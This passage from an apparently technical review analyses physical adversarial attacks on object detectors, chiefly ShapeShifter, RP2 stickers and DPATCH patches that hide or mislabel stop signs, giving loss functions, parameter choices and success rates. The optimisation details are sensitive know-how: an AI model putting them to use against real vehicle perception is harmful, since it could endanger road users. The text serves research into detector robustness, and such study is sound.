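Their own experiments give only weak support for this. Faster R-CNN also predicts boxes for a single picture, where tiny changes were enough to fool it. Large changes were necessary only when one pattern had to work in many frames. Something similar happens with classifiers, which don't predict boxes. Athalye and Sutskever's cat picture needed obvious artefacts once it had to withstand rotation as well as zooming. The variation in views could therefore explain the large patterns by itself.

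Box prediction may still make the task harder, because a change of view also changes which proposals cover the sign. The group did not measure this effect, which would require running the same optimisation on the same frames against both the full detector and a classifier given a fixed crop of the sign, then comparing how much the sign has to change to fool each.

Later work on defences also suggests that a detector's robustness depends more on what its backbone has learned than on box prediction. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, found that a detector became much more robust when its backbone had already been trained on adversarial examples, even though the detector's structure was unchanged. This doesn't rule out a contribution from box prediction.

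### The claim to be first

Lu and colleagues state that theirs are the first adversarial examples that can fool detectors, and that all the attacks they knew of targeted classifiers. Their claim to be first is wrong for digital attacks, because Xie and colleagues had posted Dense Adversary Generation nine months earlier. Lu and colleagues' December paper doesn't cite that work.

It also conflicts with the group's earlier paper from July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues), in which they wrote that their attack on YOLO "can generate adversarial images that fool detectors reliably". The iterative version lowered YOLO's detection rate on full street photographs from 30% to zero. YOLO missed 70% of the signs even when they were unaltered, many of them because they were far away, so the result is less impressive than it sounds, but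 it was still a digital attack on a detector.

Physical attacks go back further if one counts detectors that are not neural networks. In *Spoofing 2D Face Detection*, McCoyd and Wagner (2016) described a creation attack on the Viola-Jones face detector, which compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. They started with a photograph of a face and shifted random pixels towards white, keeping a change only if the detector still reported a face in all ten simulated camera images. The final picture looked like abstract dots. When they displayed it on a tablet and filmed it with a webcam, the detector reported a face 97% of the time. The tablet and webcam were fixed inside a box, so the attack didn't have to work from different views.

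The group was apparently the first to publish a printed pattern optimised against a neural detector over many views, though the sticker note by Eykholt and colleagues appeared in the same month.

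## ShapeShifter's indoor and drive-by tests against Faster R-CNN

Lu and colleagues' extreme pattern could hide a printed sign from Faster R-CNN, but it gave the attacker no control over what the detector reported instead. Four months later, *Robust Physical Adversarial Attack on Faster R-CNN Object Detector* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) introduced ShapeShifter, an attack that makes the detector label a stop sign as an object the attacker chooses. The group, from Georgia Tech and Intel, left the white lettering intact, printed the altered signs and filmed them beside a real stop sign, which the detector found in every frame. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023), this was the first work to focus on attacks with a chosen label against stop-sign detection in a general-purpose detector.

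### Expectation over transformation

ShapeShifter relies on expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and Sutskever had introduced in July 2017 with their cat picture. For a classifier, EOT searches for the altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y' \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$T$ is a range of transformations, such as zooms, rotations and brightness changes, and $t$ is one of them drawn at random. $P$ is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's label $y'$ after the transformation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws of $t$. The constraint keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original.

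The attacker can't compute this average exactly, because the range contains infinitely many transformations. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so the attacker only needs to draw a few transformations at each step and average their gradients. In this example with invented numbers, the attacker draws three views of an image that has only two pixel values. Each entry shows how fast the log-probability of the attacker's label rises as the pixel value increases.

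| | Near view | Middle view | Far view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel value | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Second pixel value | +0.2 | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

An attack on the near view alone would mostly raise the first value. That would weaken the attack in the other two views, so the average gradient hardly changes it. Changing the second value helps only a little, but it does so in all three views, so most of the step goes to that value. The next step uses three new views.

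The logarithm penalises patterns that fail badly in some views. Suppose the attacker's label has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.01 in three views of one pattern, and 0.5 in all three views of another. The first pattern has the higher average probability, 0.57, but its average log-probability is −1.64, compared with −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher under EOT.

Athalye and Sutskever acknowledge in the later version of their paper that EOT offers no guarantee for views outside the chosen range. An attacker who simulates views, rather than filming them as Lu and colleagues had to, can generate an unlimited number, but they are only as realistic as the simulation. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Object Detectors*, a short conference paper by Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, describes ShapeShifter's simple simulation, which pasted a flat picture of the sign into background photographs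 with random shifts, rotations and changes of size.

### Holding the proposals fixed

Faster R-CNN gives a separate label to every region proposal, so ShapeShifter averages the loss over proposals as well as views. With the notation slightly simplified, it solves

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{b,\,t}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L_i\big(M_t(b, \tanh w),\, y'\big)\right] + c\,\big\lVert \tanh w - o \big\rVert_2^2$$

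Here $o$ is a picture of an ordinary stop sign and $\tanh w$ is the altered one. $M_t(b, \tanh w)$ is background photograph $b$ with the altered sign pasted in under transformation $t$. The detector finds $m$ proposals in this image, and $L_i$ measures how far its output for proposal $i$ is from the attacker's label $y'$.

The proposals depend on the altered sign, but non-maximum suppression, which filters them, has no useful gradient. Chen and colleagues therefore run the proposal stage forward in each round, including suppression, and treat the coordinates of the surviving boxes as constants. They average the loss for the attacker's label over these boxes and follow its gradient back to the sign's pixels. Each round uses a new scene and new proposals.

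This is an approximation, because the gradient doesn't capture how a change to the sign would move the boxes or affect which ones are kept. Recomputing the boxes each round limits the error, and Chen and colleagues found this worked well enough in practice. Xie and colleagues had dealt with the same problem by attacking many closely packed proposals instead.

ShapeShifter treats the boxes as constants, so it does not directly try to lower the object scores in the proposal stage. The detector can still miss the sign if no label in any box on it scores above the detection threshold. Chen and colleagues later added scripts to their published code that attack the proposal stage, alone or together with the labels.

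For an untargeted attack, ShapeShifter reverses the sign of the loss and sets $y'$ to "stop sign", so the optimisation pushes the detector away from the correct label but not towards any particular wrong one.

### Keeping the sign recognisable

The function $\tanh$ keeps the colours valid. The detector's software represents pixel values as numbers between −1 and 1, and an ordinary gradient step could push them outside this range. The attack instead adjusts $w$, which can be any number, and $\tanh$ converts it to a value within the range. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, $w = 0$ gives 127.5, $w = 2$ gives about 250, and larger values of $w$ approach 255. Clipping would also keep the values in range, but a value past the limit would have zero gradient, so the optimisation might not be able to bring it back.

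The weight $c$ sets how heavily the attack penalizes departures from the ordinary sign. A smaller $c$ gives a more conspicuous pattern that better survives printing and changes of view. Chen and colleagues chose it by hand, looking for patterns that worked well in image files while staying as red as possible. They made a strong and a weak version for each of three goals: "person", "sports ball" and no chosen label. For "person", they set $c$ to 0.005 for the strong version and 0.01 for the weak one. For the other two goals, the values were 0.002 and 0.005. Because 0.005 produced both the strong "person" sign and the weak "sports ball" sign, $c$ can't be used to compare strength across labels.

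At first, a sign robust enough to print needed such a small $c$ that people had trouble recognising the sign. The squared distance treats equal changes to white and red pixels the same, but people notice colour changes more on light surfaces. Chen and colleagues therefore changed only the red part of the sign, which let them make larger changes there while keeping the word "STOP" readable. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues do not explain clearly how this masking worked. The simplest way would be to mask the flat picture of the sign before pasting it into the scene.

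The choice of target label also matters. Chen and colleagues picked "person" and "sports ball" because they considered these objects fairly similar to stop signs in size and shape. They noticed that the detector could recognise some classes, such as kites, when they were small in the picture, but not others, such as trucks. It would therefore be hard to make the detector mistake a distant sign for a truck.

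### Fifteen positions indoors

Chen and colleagues attacked a publicly available Faster R-CNN with an Inception-v2 backbone, trained on COCO. They printed all six signs and photographed each from 15 positions. Five positions were 5 feet away, at angles of 0 (straight ahead), 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The other ten were between 10 and 40 feet away at no more than 30 degrees, and the three furthest were all straight ahead.

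ShapeShifter counted an attack with a chosen label as successful if that label had the highest score of any box. Its wider count included every result in which "stop sign" did not score highest. The detector could still report a stop sign with a lower score, so the last column of the table gives the number of photographs without any stop-sign box. This stricter count comes from the group's transfer test on the same photographs.

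| Sign | Chosen label scores highest | "Stop sign" does not score highest | No stop-sign box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, strong | 13 of 15 (87%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 12 of 15 |
| Sports ball, strong | 6 of 15 (40%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 14 of 15 |
| No chosen label, strong | – | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 15 |
| Person, weak | 2 of 15 (13%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | not reported |
| Sports ball, weak | 4 of 15 (27%) | 8 of 15 (53%) | not reported |
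| No chosen label, weak | – | 8 of 15 (53%) | not reported |

The last column is probably the most relevant for a car, since software that acts on every stop-sign box would still brake when the detector reports both a person and a stop sign. By this count, the strong "person" sign succeeded in 80% of the photographs instead of 93%. With one photograph per position, each photograph changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points.

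Chen and colleagues counted every box with a score of at least 0.3, although the software's default was 0.5. They describe this as stricter on the attacker, which is true for hiding the sign, because a low-scoring stop-sign box still counts as a detection. But it is more lenient when the attack aims for a chosen label, since a low-scoring "person" box counts as a success. Four of the 13 "person" results scored between 0.41 and 0.49, so the success rate would have been 60% at the default threshold.

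All six signs failed at 60 degrees, where the detector labelled the strong ones as stop signs with scores of 0.93, 0.70 and 0.88. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which had not simulated the distortion of a sign seen from the side. Rotating a flat picture of a sign doesn't make the sign narrower, as viewing it from the side does. The strong "person" and "sports ball" signs still worked at 45 degrees, where a sign appears about 30% narrower, so the patterns tolerated some distortion they had not been optimised for. The group tested the two steepest angles only at 5 feet.

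The weak signs did much worse, as expected, but some of the difference may come from the printing. To save time, Chen and colleagues printed the strong signs on a photo printer and the weak ones on a different machine.

### Three approaches in a car park

For the drive-by tests, the researchers put each strong sign beside a real stop sign in a car park. They started about 200 feet away and drove towards the signs at 5 to 15 miles an hour, filming in 4K at 24 frames per second with a phone on the windscreen. They ran the detector on every frame, again with a threshold of 0.3.

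| Sign | Frames | Chosen label | "Stop sign" | Other label | Nothing reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 190 | 1 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 161 | 0 | 0 | 284 |
| No chosen label | 367 | – | 0 | 6 (bird) | 361 |

(In one of the 161 "sports ball" frames, the detector also reported an apple.)

The detector recognised the altered signs in one frame out of 1,217 and the real sign in all of them. Because the real sign was in the same frames, distance, light and camera quality can't explain the misses. That makes it a much better control than in Lu and colleagues' road test.

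Outdoors, the signs went undetected far more often than they took on the chosen label. The "person" sign had that label in 87% of the indoor photographs but in only 47% of the drive-by frames. The sign without a chosen label was the weakest of the strong signs indoors, but outdoors it almost always went undetected. Distance is a likely reason, since at a steady speed about four fifths of the frames would come from more than 40 feet away, beyond the furthest indoor position. At that range, a pattern may suppress the "stop sign" label without looking enough like anything else to get another label. The "sports ball" labels appeared as the car got closer.

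The "sports ball" label is partly right. Chen and colleagues concede that the upper right corner of the sign looks as if someone had painted a baseball or tennis ball on it, and the detector drew its box around that part. The detector still made an error by missing the stop sign. The "person" sign, by contrast, contains nothing that people would recognise as a person.

The first version of the paper gives different counts for the same tests. It has 380 frames for the "person" sign, with 143 labelled "person", and 421 frames for the "sports ball" sign, with 47 labelled "sports ball". The published version has 24 more frames for the "sports ball" sign but 114 more "sports ball" labels, so the extra footage can't account for the change. The group must have processed or counted the frames differently, but neither version explains the change. The rate for the chosen label is therefore less certain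 than it looks in the table. Both versions give the same stop-sign detection counts of one, zero and zero.

### Other detectors on the same photographs

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues ran other COCO-trained detectors on the 15 indoor photographs of each strong sign. The table shows the number of photographs in which each detector still found a stop sign, so a high number means the attack failed. They report testing eight other models, but one of the eight in their results is the attacked model itself.

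| Detector and backbone | Person | Sports ball | No chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-v2 (attacked) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 1 | 0 | 12 |
| SSD, MobileNet-v2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-v2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

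Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack fails to transfer to most models, probably because iterative attacks tend to fit one model closely. This conclusion fits the sign without a chosen label well, since the seven other detectors found it in 102 of 105 cases. It fits the "person" sign less well, because those detectors found it in 60 of 105 cases and three of them missed it in at least 11 of the 15 photographs. Both signs came from the same iterative method, so the method alone can't explain the difference.

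The backbone does not predict the result either. SSD with Inception-v2 has the same backbone design as the attacked model but detected the "person" sign in 11 photographs, while R-FCN with a ResNet backbone detected it in only four. Faster R-CNN with Inception-ResNet-v2, which has a larger, related backbone, missed the "person" and "sports ball" signs slightly more often than the attacked model did.

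The drive-by control, like Lu and colleagues' control, does not show whether the optimisation caused the misses or whether simply covering the red surface would have been enough. The table helps answer this. Several detectors found the altered signs in all 15 photographs, often with scores close to 1. The printed signs therefore kept enough of a stop sign's features for other detectors to recognise them, at least up to 40 feet away, and the attacked model's errors must come largely from the specific pattern. Chen and colleagues also show four unusual stop signs from COCO pictures, including some with graffiti, stickers or foreign lettering, and the attacked detector found all of them. However, they selected these examples, and the detector was trained on COCO.

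### From a car park to a real car

The drive-by tests show that one printed pattern can hide a stop sign from one known detector for almost an entire approach. The frames come from only three recordings, one for each sign. Each lasted 15 to 19 seconds, so the car averaged roughly 8 miles an hour over 200 feet. At 25 miles an hour, the same approach would take about five and a half seconds and produce about 130 frames, with more motion blur. The attackers also had the model's weights, and the transfer results give little reason to expect that the same sign would work on an unknown detector.

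*SoK* (2022), a review of attacks on automated driving, reports reproducing ShapeShifter's frame-by-frame results, with success rates very similar to the original ones overall and at particular distances and angles. The original group had published its code, which made this easier.

Chen and colleagues caution that many real systems probably don't use a ready-made detector like the one they attacked, because a system built for safety has little reason to recognise sports balls. They write that it "remains to be shown" whether such attacks work on safety-critical systems. Georgia Tech's press office was less careful in *Erasing Stop Signs* (2018), which quotes Chen as saying that ShapeShifter had succeeded in attacking self-driving cars that use Faster R-CNN. The published tests used a phone on a windscreen and a detector that did not control a vehicle.

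In *Talk Proposal*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) still described the threat to real systems as the question they wanted to answer. They reported that making such attacks work had usually taken repeated rounds of designing, printing and testing, because real views are hard to model accurately. They used a driving simulator to speed this up. In the simulator, an ordinary detector could recognise a stop sign from depth measurements alone. A printed pattern changes a sign's colours but not its shape, so a car that also measured depth might still find the sign.

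## Posters and stickers tested against YOLO v2

ShapeShifter requires an attacker to print a new face for the whole sign. The group that had made altered stop signs for classifiers wanted to fool a detector with just two stickers on a real sign. In their note of December 2017, four months before ShapeShifter, Eykholt and colleagues showed phone pictures and frames from a short video of such a sign. In the video, YOLO v2 found the sign only when the camera was close. In a blog post at the end of that month, Evtimov and colleagues put that distance at about 3 to 4 feet. They gave the same distance for Faster R-CNN, although the stickers fooled it less often. Neither text gave frame counts or more than an outline of the algorithm. The workshop paper that Eykholt and colleagues presented in Baltimore in August 2018 gave the counts and described the algorithm in more detail.

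### Robust Physical Perturbations

The detector attack is a modified version of Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, designed for classifiers. RP2 produced the signs that YOLO and Faster R-CNN still recognised when Lu and colleagues re-tested them. It searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

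$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS}(M_x\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask $M_x$ is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it removes the perturbation outside the allowed area. An octagonal mask gives a poster that covers the sign, and a mask with two horizontal bars gives two stickers. The first term is a norm that measures the overall size of the perturbation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that term. Evtimov and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to get a faint pattern for the arrow on a right-turn sign.

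NPS is the non-printability score, a penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce. It comes from an attack of 2016 that used printed spectacle frames to fool face recognition. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, list what they had asked of those frames: the pattern had to survive small changes of pose, change smoothly from one pixel to the next, and use printable colours. The score compares every colour $\hat p$ in the pattern's set of colours $R$ with every colour $p'$ in a list $P$ of printable ones:

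$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\in R}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). A pattern pixel of 0.5 matches a printable shade exactly, so it scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0. A pixel of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. Minimising the sum of these scores therefore pulls each colour towards a printable one.

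The last term averages the classifier's loss over $X^V$, a set of photographs of the real sign from different distances and angles and in different light. The alignment function $T_i$ fits the pattern to the sign in photograph $i$, tilting it if the sign is tilted. For a classifier, $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, such as a speed limit, and the loss $J$ is high when that label has a low probability. The method resembles expectation over transformation, except that photographs supply the distances and angles and only some effects, such as lighting, are simulated.

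RP2 also fooled Inception v3, which takes much larger pictures than the 32 by 32 pixels of the road-sign classifiers. With a sticker on a microwave oven, Evtimov and colleagues made Inception v3 report a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, taken from 2 to 20 feet away. The road-sign classifiers' small input, which Lu and colleagues gave as one reason for the attack's success, therefore can't fully explain it.

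### Position and the detector's grid

For the detector version, Eykholt and colleagues changed the loss, the set of views and the size penalty:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(M_x\cdot\delta) + \mathrm{NPS}(M_x\cdot\delta) + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J_d\big(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

The label $y^*$ is now "stop sign", the one to suppress, and $J_d$ is the highest stop-sign probability in any of YOLO v2's 1,805 boxes. The loss does not control what the model detects instead. In one video from Evtimov's conference display, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, YOLO misses the sign, and in another it detects an umbrella.

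The group changed the views because, in its first attempts, a pattern stopped working when the sign moved from its original position in the picture. Classifier attacks largely avoid this problem because each picture is cropped to the sign. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped by hand, and they later measured how much this helped by cropping almost at random, requiring only that most of the sign be in the picture. The rectangular stickers then produced the chosen label on LISA-CNN 70% of the time, compared with 100% for careful crops, and on GTSRB-CNN 60% of the time, compared with 80%. The two classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. Careful cropping had therefore inflated the success rate for the chosen label, but it didn't explain why the classifiers failed to recognize the stop sign.

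In YOLO v2, the position of the sign also determines which grid cell should detect it. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so if the centre of the sign is 310 pixels from the left edge of a 608-pixel picture, it lies in the tenth cell, which runs from 288 to 320. If the sign moves 16 pixels to the right, its centre falls in the eleventh cell, and the attack has to suppress a different set of five boxes.

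YOLO v2 applies the same filters at every grid cell, although Eykholt and colleagues write that the network weights change along with the cell. Their description fits the original YOLO, whose last layers have separate weights for each cell. If the whole scene moved by exactly 32 pixels, YOLO v2's predictions would move by one cell, apart from effects near the edge of the picture. A smaller move changes how the pattern falls on the feature grid, since a stripe that filled one position may now be split between two. The background around the sign changes as well. The group thought the background was the likely reason for the early failures, but it ran no test to separate this effect from that of the pattern's position on the grid.

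To solve this, they placed the sign at a random position and rotation in every round of the optimisation. The alignment function then only has to apply the same position and rotation to the pattern, which is much easier than fitting a pattern to a sign photographed from the side. This simplification may have had a drawback, because the same paper suggests that attacks relying on simulation alone miss subtleties of the physical world. The paper also leaves unclear how much the sign's size varied. Its introduction mentions changes of size and perspective, but its description of the method covers only position and rotation.

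### Total variation

With the original norm, the optimisation produced pixelated patterns, which worked less well the further away the camera was. Eykholt and colleagues therefore replaced the norm with total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j}\lvert\delta_{i+1,j}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert + \lvert\delta_{i,j+1}-\delta_{i,j}\rvert$$

A patch of 2 by 2 pixels has four pairs of neighbours, two vertical and two horizontal. In the checkerboard below, all four pairs differ by 1, so the total variation is 4. In the striped patch, only the two vertical pairs differ.

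| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | Euclidean norm | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Stripe | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Uniform | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |

The norm is the same for the checkerboard and the stripe because it ignores how the pixels are arranged. It penalises the uniform patch most heavily, although a distant camera would capture that pattern best.

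A sign that is 120 pixels wide in a picture taken from 10 feet is 40 pixels wide from 30 feet. Each pixel in the distant picture averages a block of about 3 by 3 pixels from the near one. If the pattern alternates between black and white at every pixel, each block contains four or five white pixels out of nine, and the distant camera records an almost even grey. A solid bar 30 pixels wide shrinks to 10 pixels but stays solid. Penalising total variation steers the optimisation towards solid shapes like the bar. Eykholt and colleagues report that this increased the attack's range, but they give no success rates with and without the penalty.

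The spectacle frames of 2016 had already included a smoothness requirement, which RP2 had left out. Smoothness did not disguise the patterns, however, as Sharif and colleagues found that people could still tell them from those on real glasses. Total variation also does not directly limit how far the pattern departs from the sign's own colours, because it penalises a solid block of any strength only at its edges. If the stickers look like graffiti, as the group intended, this is mostly because of the mask.

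### Missed frames indoors and outdoors

For the poster attack, Eykholt and colleagues covered a real stop sign with a full-size print. For the sticker attack, they cut the two bars out of a print and used the rest as a stencil to position them on the sign. Each recording lasted several seconds, starting 30 feet away and continuing until the sign was out of view. Eykholt and colleagues computed both patterns on YOLO v2, so the results for Faster R-CNN measure how well the patterns transfer to another detector. The table gives the number of frames in which each detector reported no stop sign.

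| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 156 of 215 (72.6%) |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (85.9%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 146 of 248 (58.9%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

YOLO v2 missed the sign in most frames of all four recordings at a detection threshold of 0.1, which makes the attack harder than the default of 0.25 used for the note. Indoors, the stickers worked almost as well as the poster, although they left most of the sign's lettering and outline intact. The blog post of December 2017 said that YOLO failed to detect the sign in almost all frames, but in the outdoor recording with stickers, it detected the sign in more than a third of frames.

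The paper doesn't report a miss rate for an unaltered sign in the same places. The earlier evaluation of RP2 on classifiers included this control. An image counted as a success only if the classifier correctly identified a clean sign photographed from the same distance and angle. Some of the misses in the table may therefore be ordinary detector errors, particularly outdoors and in the last frames, where part of the sign is out of view.

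One observation in the paper partly fills the gap. As the stickers began to leave the picture, YOLO detected the stop sign very frequently, even though only part of the sign was in view. It could evidently recognise the real sign in those recordings without the stickers, so the stickers probably caused many of the earlier misses. But the observation was made at close range, so it is weak evidence about a sign 30 feet away. It also doesn't help with the poster, because some of the poster's pattern stayed in view until the end.

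The lack of a control matters most for Faster R-CNN. At its threshold of 0.8, even fairly confident detections count as misses, so the poster's 85.9% doesn't show that it transferred perfectly. Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign outdoors in only 18.9% of frames, and an unaltered sign might account for some of those. Eykholt and colleagues call the outdoor transfer rates moderate, but their abstract gives only the poster's figures. They say they ran both detectors on the same videos, yet the outdoor sticker recording has 230 frames for YOLO and 249 for Faster R-CNN. The other totals differ too, and the paper doesn't explain why.

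These recordings are a much easier test for the attacker than ShapeShifter's drive from 200 feet. If they were shot at 30 frames per second, a common rate for phone cameras, 209 to 249 frames would last seven or eight seconds, so the camera would have approached at about walking pace. Eykholt and colleagues list moving vehicles among the settings that still needed testing. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers 30 feet in 0.8 seconds and needs roughly that distance to stop even if it brakes hard at once, so the detector's output before the last 30 feet matters more than the results in the table.

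The researchers argue that a real system would act on the majority of its predictions and that their attack fools YOLO in most frames. This is true across the recordings as a whole, but a car that relies on the majority of recent frames could still recognise the sign near the end, too late to stop. It is uncertain whether the patterns would also work from further away. A distant sign is harder to detect, but the group found that distance, poor light and sharp angles could blur the pattern until only the sign's shape, colour and lettering remained, and the attack then failed. They suggested attaching pieces to the sign's edge to change its outline. Later groups built attacks that hid signs, or made them appear, from much further away.

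### Stickers reported as stop signs

The workshop paper also introduced a creation attack, in which a sticker on a plain surface makes YOLO v2 report a stop sign. McCoyd and Wagner had done something similar with faces in 2016, but on a detector that was not a neural network. YOLO reports an object only if the box confidence and the class probability are both high. According to the paper, the attack first raises the box confidence to 0.2 and then concentrates on the stop-sign probability, placing the sticker in a random part of the scene at each step.

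The printed loss does not match this description:

$$\text{object} = \big[P_{\text{box}} > \tau\big], \qquad J_c = \text{object} + (1-\text{object})\cdot P_{\text{stop}}$$

Here $P_{\text{box}}$ is the box confidence, $P_{\text{stop}}$ is the stop-sign probability for the same box, and $\tau$ is 0.2. The value of "object" is 1 if the confidence exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Below the threshold, the loss is therefore just the stop-sign probability, with nothing to raise the box confidence. Above it, the loss is 1 whatever the sticker looks like, so the stop-sign probability drops out exactly where the text says the work on it begins. The workshop's own copy of the paper has the same formula. A quantity that fits the text, to be maximised, would be

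$$J_c = \begin{cases} P_{\text{box}} & \text{if } P_{\text{box}} \le \tau \\ \tau + P_{\text{stop}} & \text{if } P_{\text{box}} > \tau \end{cases}$$

This is a reconstruction, and the group's software may have used something else.

The value of 0.2 follows from the detection threshold. A box with a confidence of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.1, just enough for the detector to keep it. At YOLO v2's default threshold of 0.25, the detector would discard that box. The low threshold therefore made the creation attack easier, although it had made the disappearance attack harder.

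Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the sticker on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLO v2 reported nonexistent stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. The result varied with the stickers' size, their surroundings and camera movement. The researchers thought this was because they had simulated fewer changes of view than for the disappearance attack, and they called the results preliminary. Several copies in one scene give the attack several chances per frame, so the rate for a single sticker could be lower.

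### Stickers that worked and stickers that failed

In the same month as the sticker note, Lu and colleagues concluded that "localized attacks fail", because their patterns on part of a stop sign had hidden the sign only at a distance, if at all. The patterns had this limited effect even in image files, with no printer or camera to weaken them, whereas the stickers worked on a real sign.

The difference in detectors may be part of the explanation. Lu and colleagues attacked Faster R-CNN, while the stickers were optimised to fool YOLO v2 and transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN outdoors. But Faster R-CNN missed the stickered sign in 59% of the indoor frames. Unless it also missed many unaltered signs indoors, a pattern on part of a sign can fool Faster R-CNN too.

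The search methods also differed. Lu and colleagues fitted their patterns to a small set of filmed views, while the sticker attack sampled new positions and rotations in every round and favoured smooth patterns. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the size and placement of the stickers. Nobody ran the two methods with the same mask on the same detector, so the published results can't show which factor was decisive. In both sets of results, a sign was hard to hide at very close range.

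RP2 became a standard way to compute stickers for signs. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark for patches on traffic signs, uses RP2 against Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and the transformer-based DINO, all trained on road signs. The simulated attacker has five images from the benchmark and computes one patch for each type of sign, on the assumption that an attacker would rather distribute a single sticker that works on every stop sign than design one for each sign.

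## Patches that hide objects they do not touch

The printed attacks on stop signs all changed the sign itself. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead put a printed sticker next to the object. The classifier VGG16 gave "banana" a probability of 97% for a photo of a banana on a table, but gave "toaster" 99% when the sticker was on the table too. In 2018 another group reported that a small patch in the corner of a picture could make a detector miss nearly everything else in it. A re-test in 2019 found that the group had used pixel values no real image can contain, but the re-test also produced a patch that worked in front of a webcam.

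### One label or thousands of boxes

Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in scenes they had never seen, so they searched for the pattern $p$ that solves

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\big[\log P(\hat y \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The function $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as a rotation or a change of size, to the patch and pastes it into photograph $x$ at location $l$. The label $\hat y$ is "toaster". This method extends expectation over transformation by also averaging over many background photographs. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, fooled the classifiers much less often than the patch did.

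Brown and colleagues think the patch works because each of a classifier's training images has only one correct label. The network therefore learns to pick out the most conspicuous item, and the patch is more conspicuous than any real object. They expected a detector to label the patch "toaster" and process the rest of the picture normally.

In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the toaster patch on Faster R-CNN, which still recognised all the objects in the scene. They attributed the failure to the number of targets, because the patch would have to affect about 20,000 candidate boxes instead of one label. This is plausible, but they show only one example, and the patch had been optimised on classifiers. As with the stop signs that Lu and colleagues re-tested, it may have transferred poorly to a detector.

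### The patch as the only true object

Liu and colleagues then optimised a patch on the detector itself. They pasted a square of random pixels into each training photograph and replaced the list of true objects with a single entry, a box around the patch with a label of their choice. With the detector's weights fixed, they changed the patch to lower the detector's ordinary training loss:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,s}\big[L\big(A(x, s, P);\, y_t, B_t\big)\big]$$

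Here $s$ is the patch's position, $y_t$ its label and $B_t$ its box. The loss $L$ covers both the box and the label, so the attack works on both together. For an untargeted attack, Liu and colleagues set the label to 0 instead of choosing a class. In both cases, they wanted the detector to report only the patch. When they counted where the candidate boxes fell, most were around the patch.

The default patch was 40 by 40 pixels and sat in the top left corner, though some targeted patches were only 20 by 20. The table gives the mAP on PASCAL VOC.

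| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.10 | 65.70 |
| Untargeted | 2.90 | 0.00 |
| Targeted | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Computed on the other detector | 1.72 | 0.02 |
| Untargeted, computed on COCO images | 28.00 | 24.34 |

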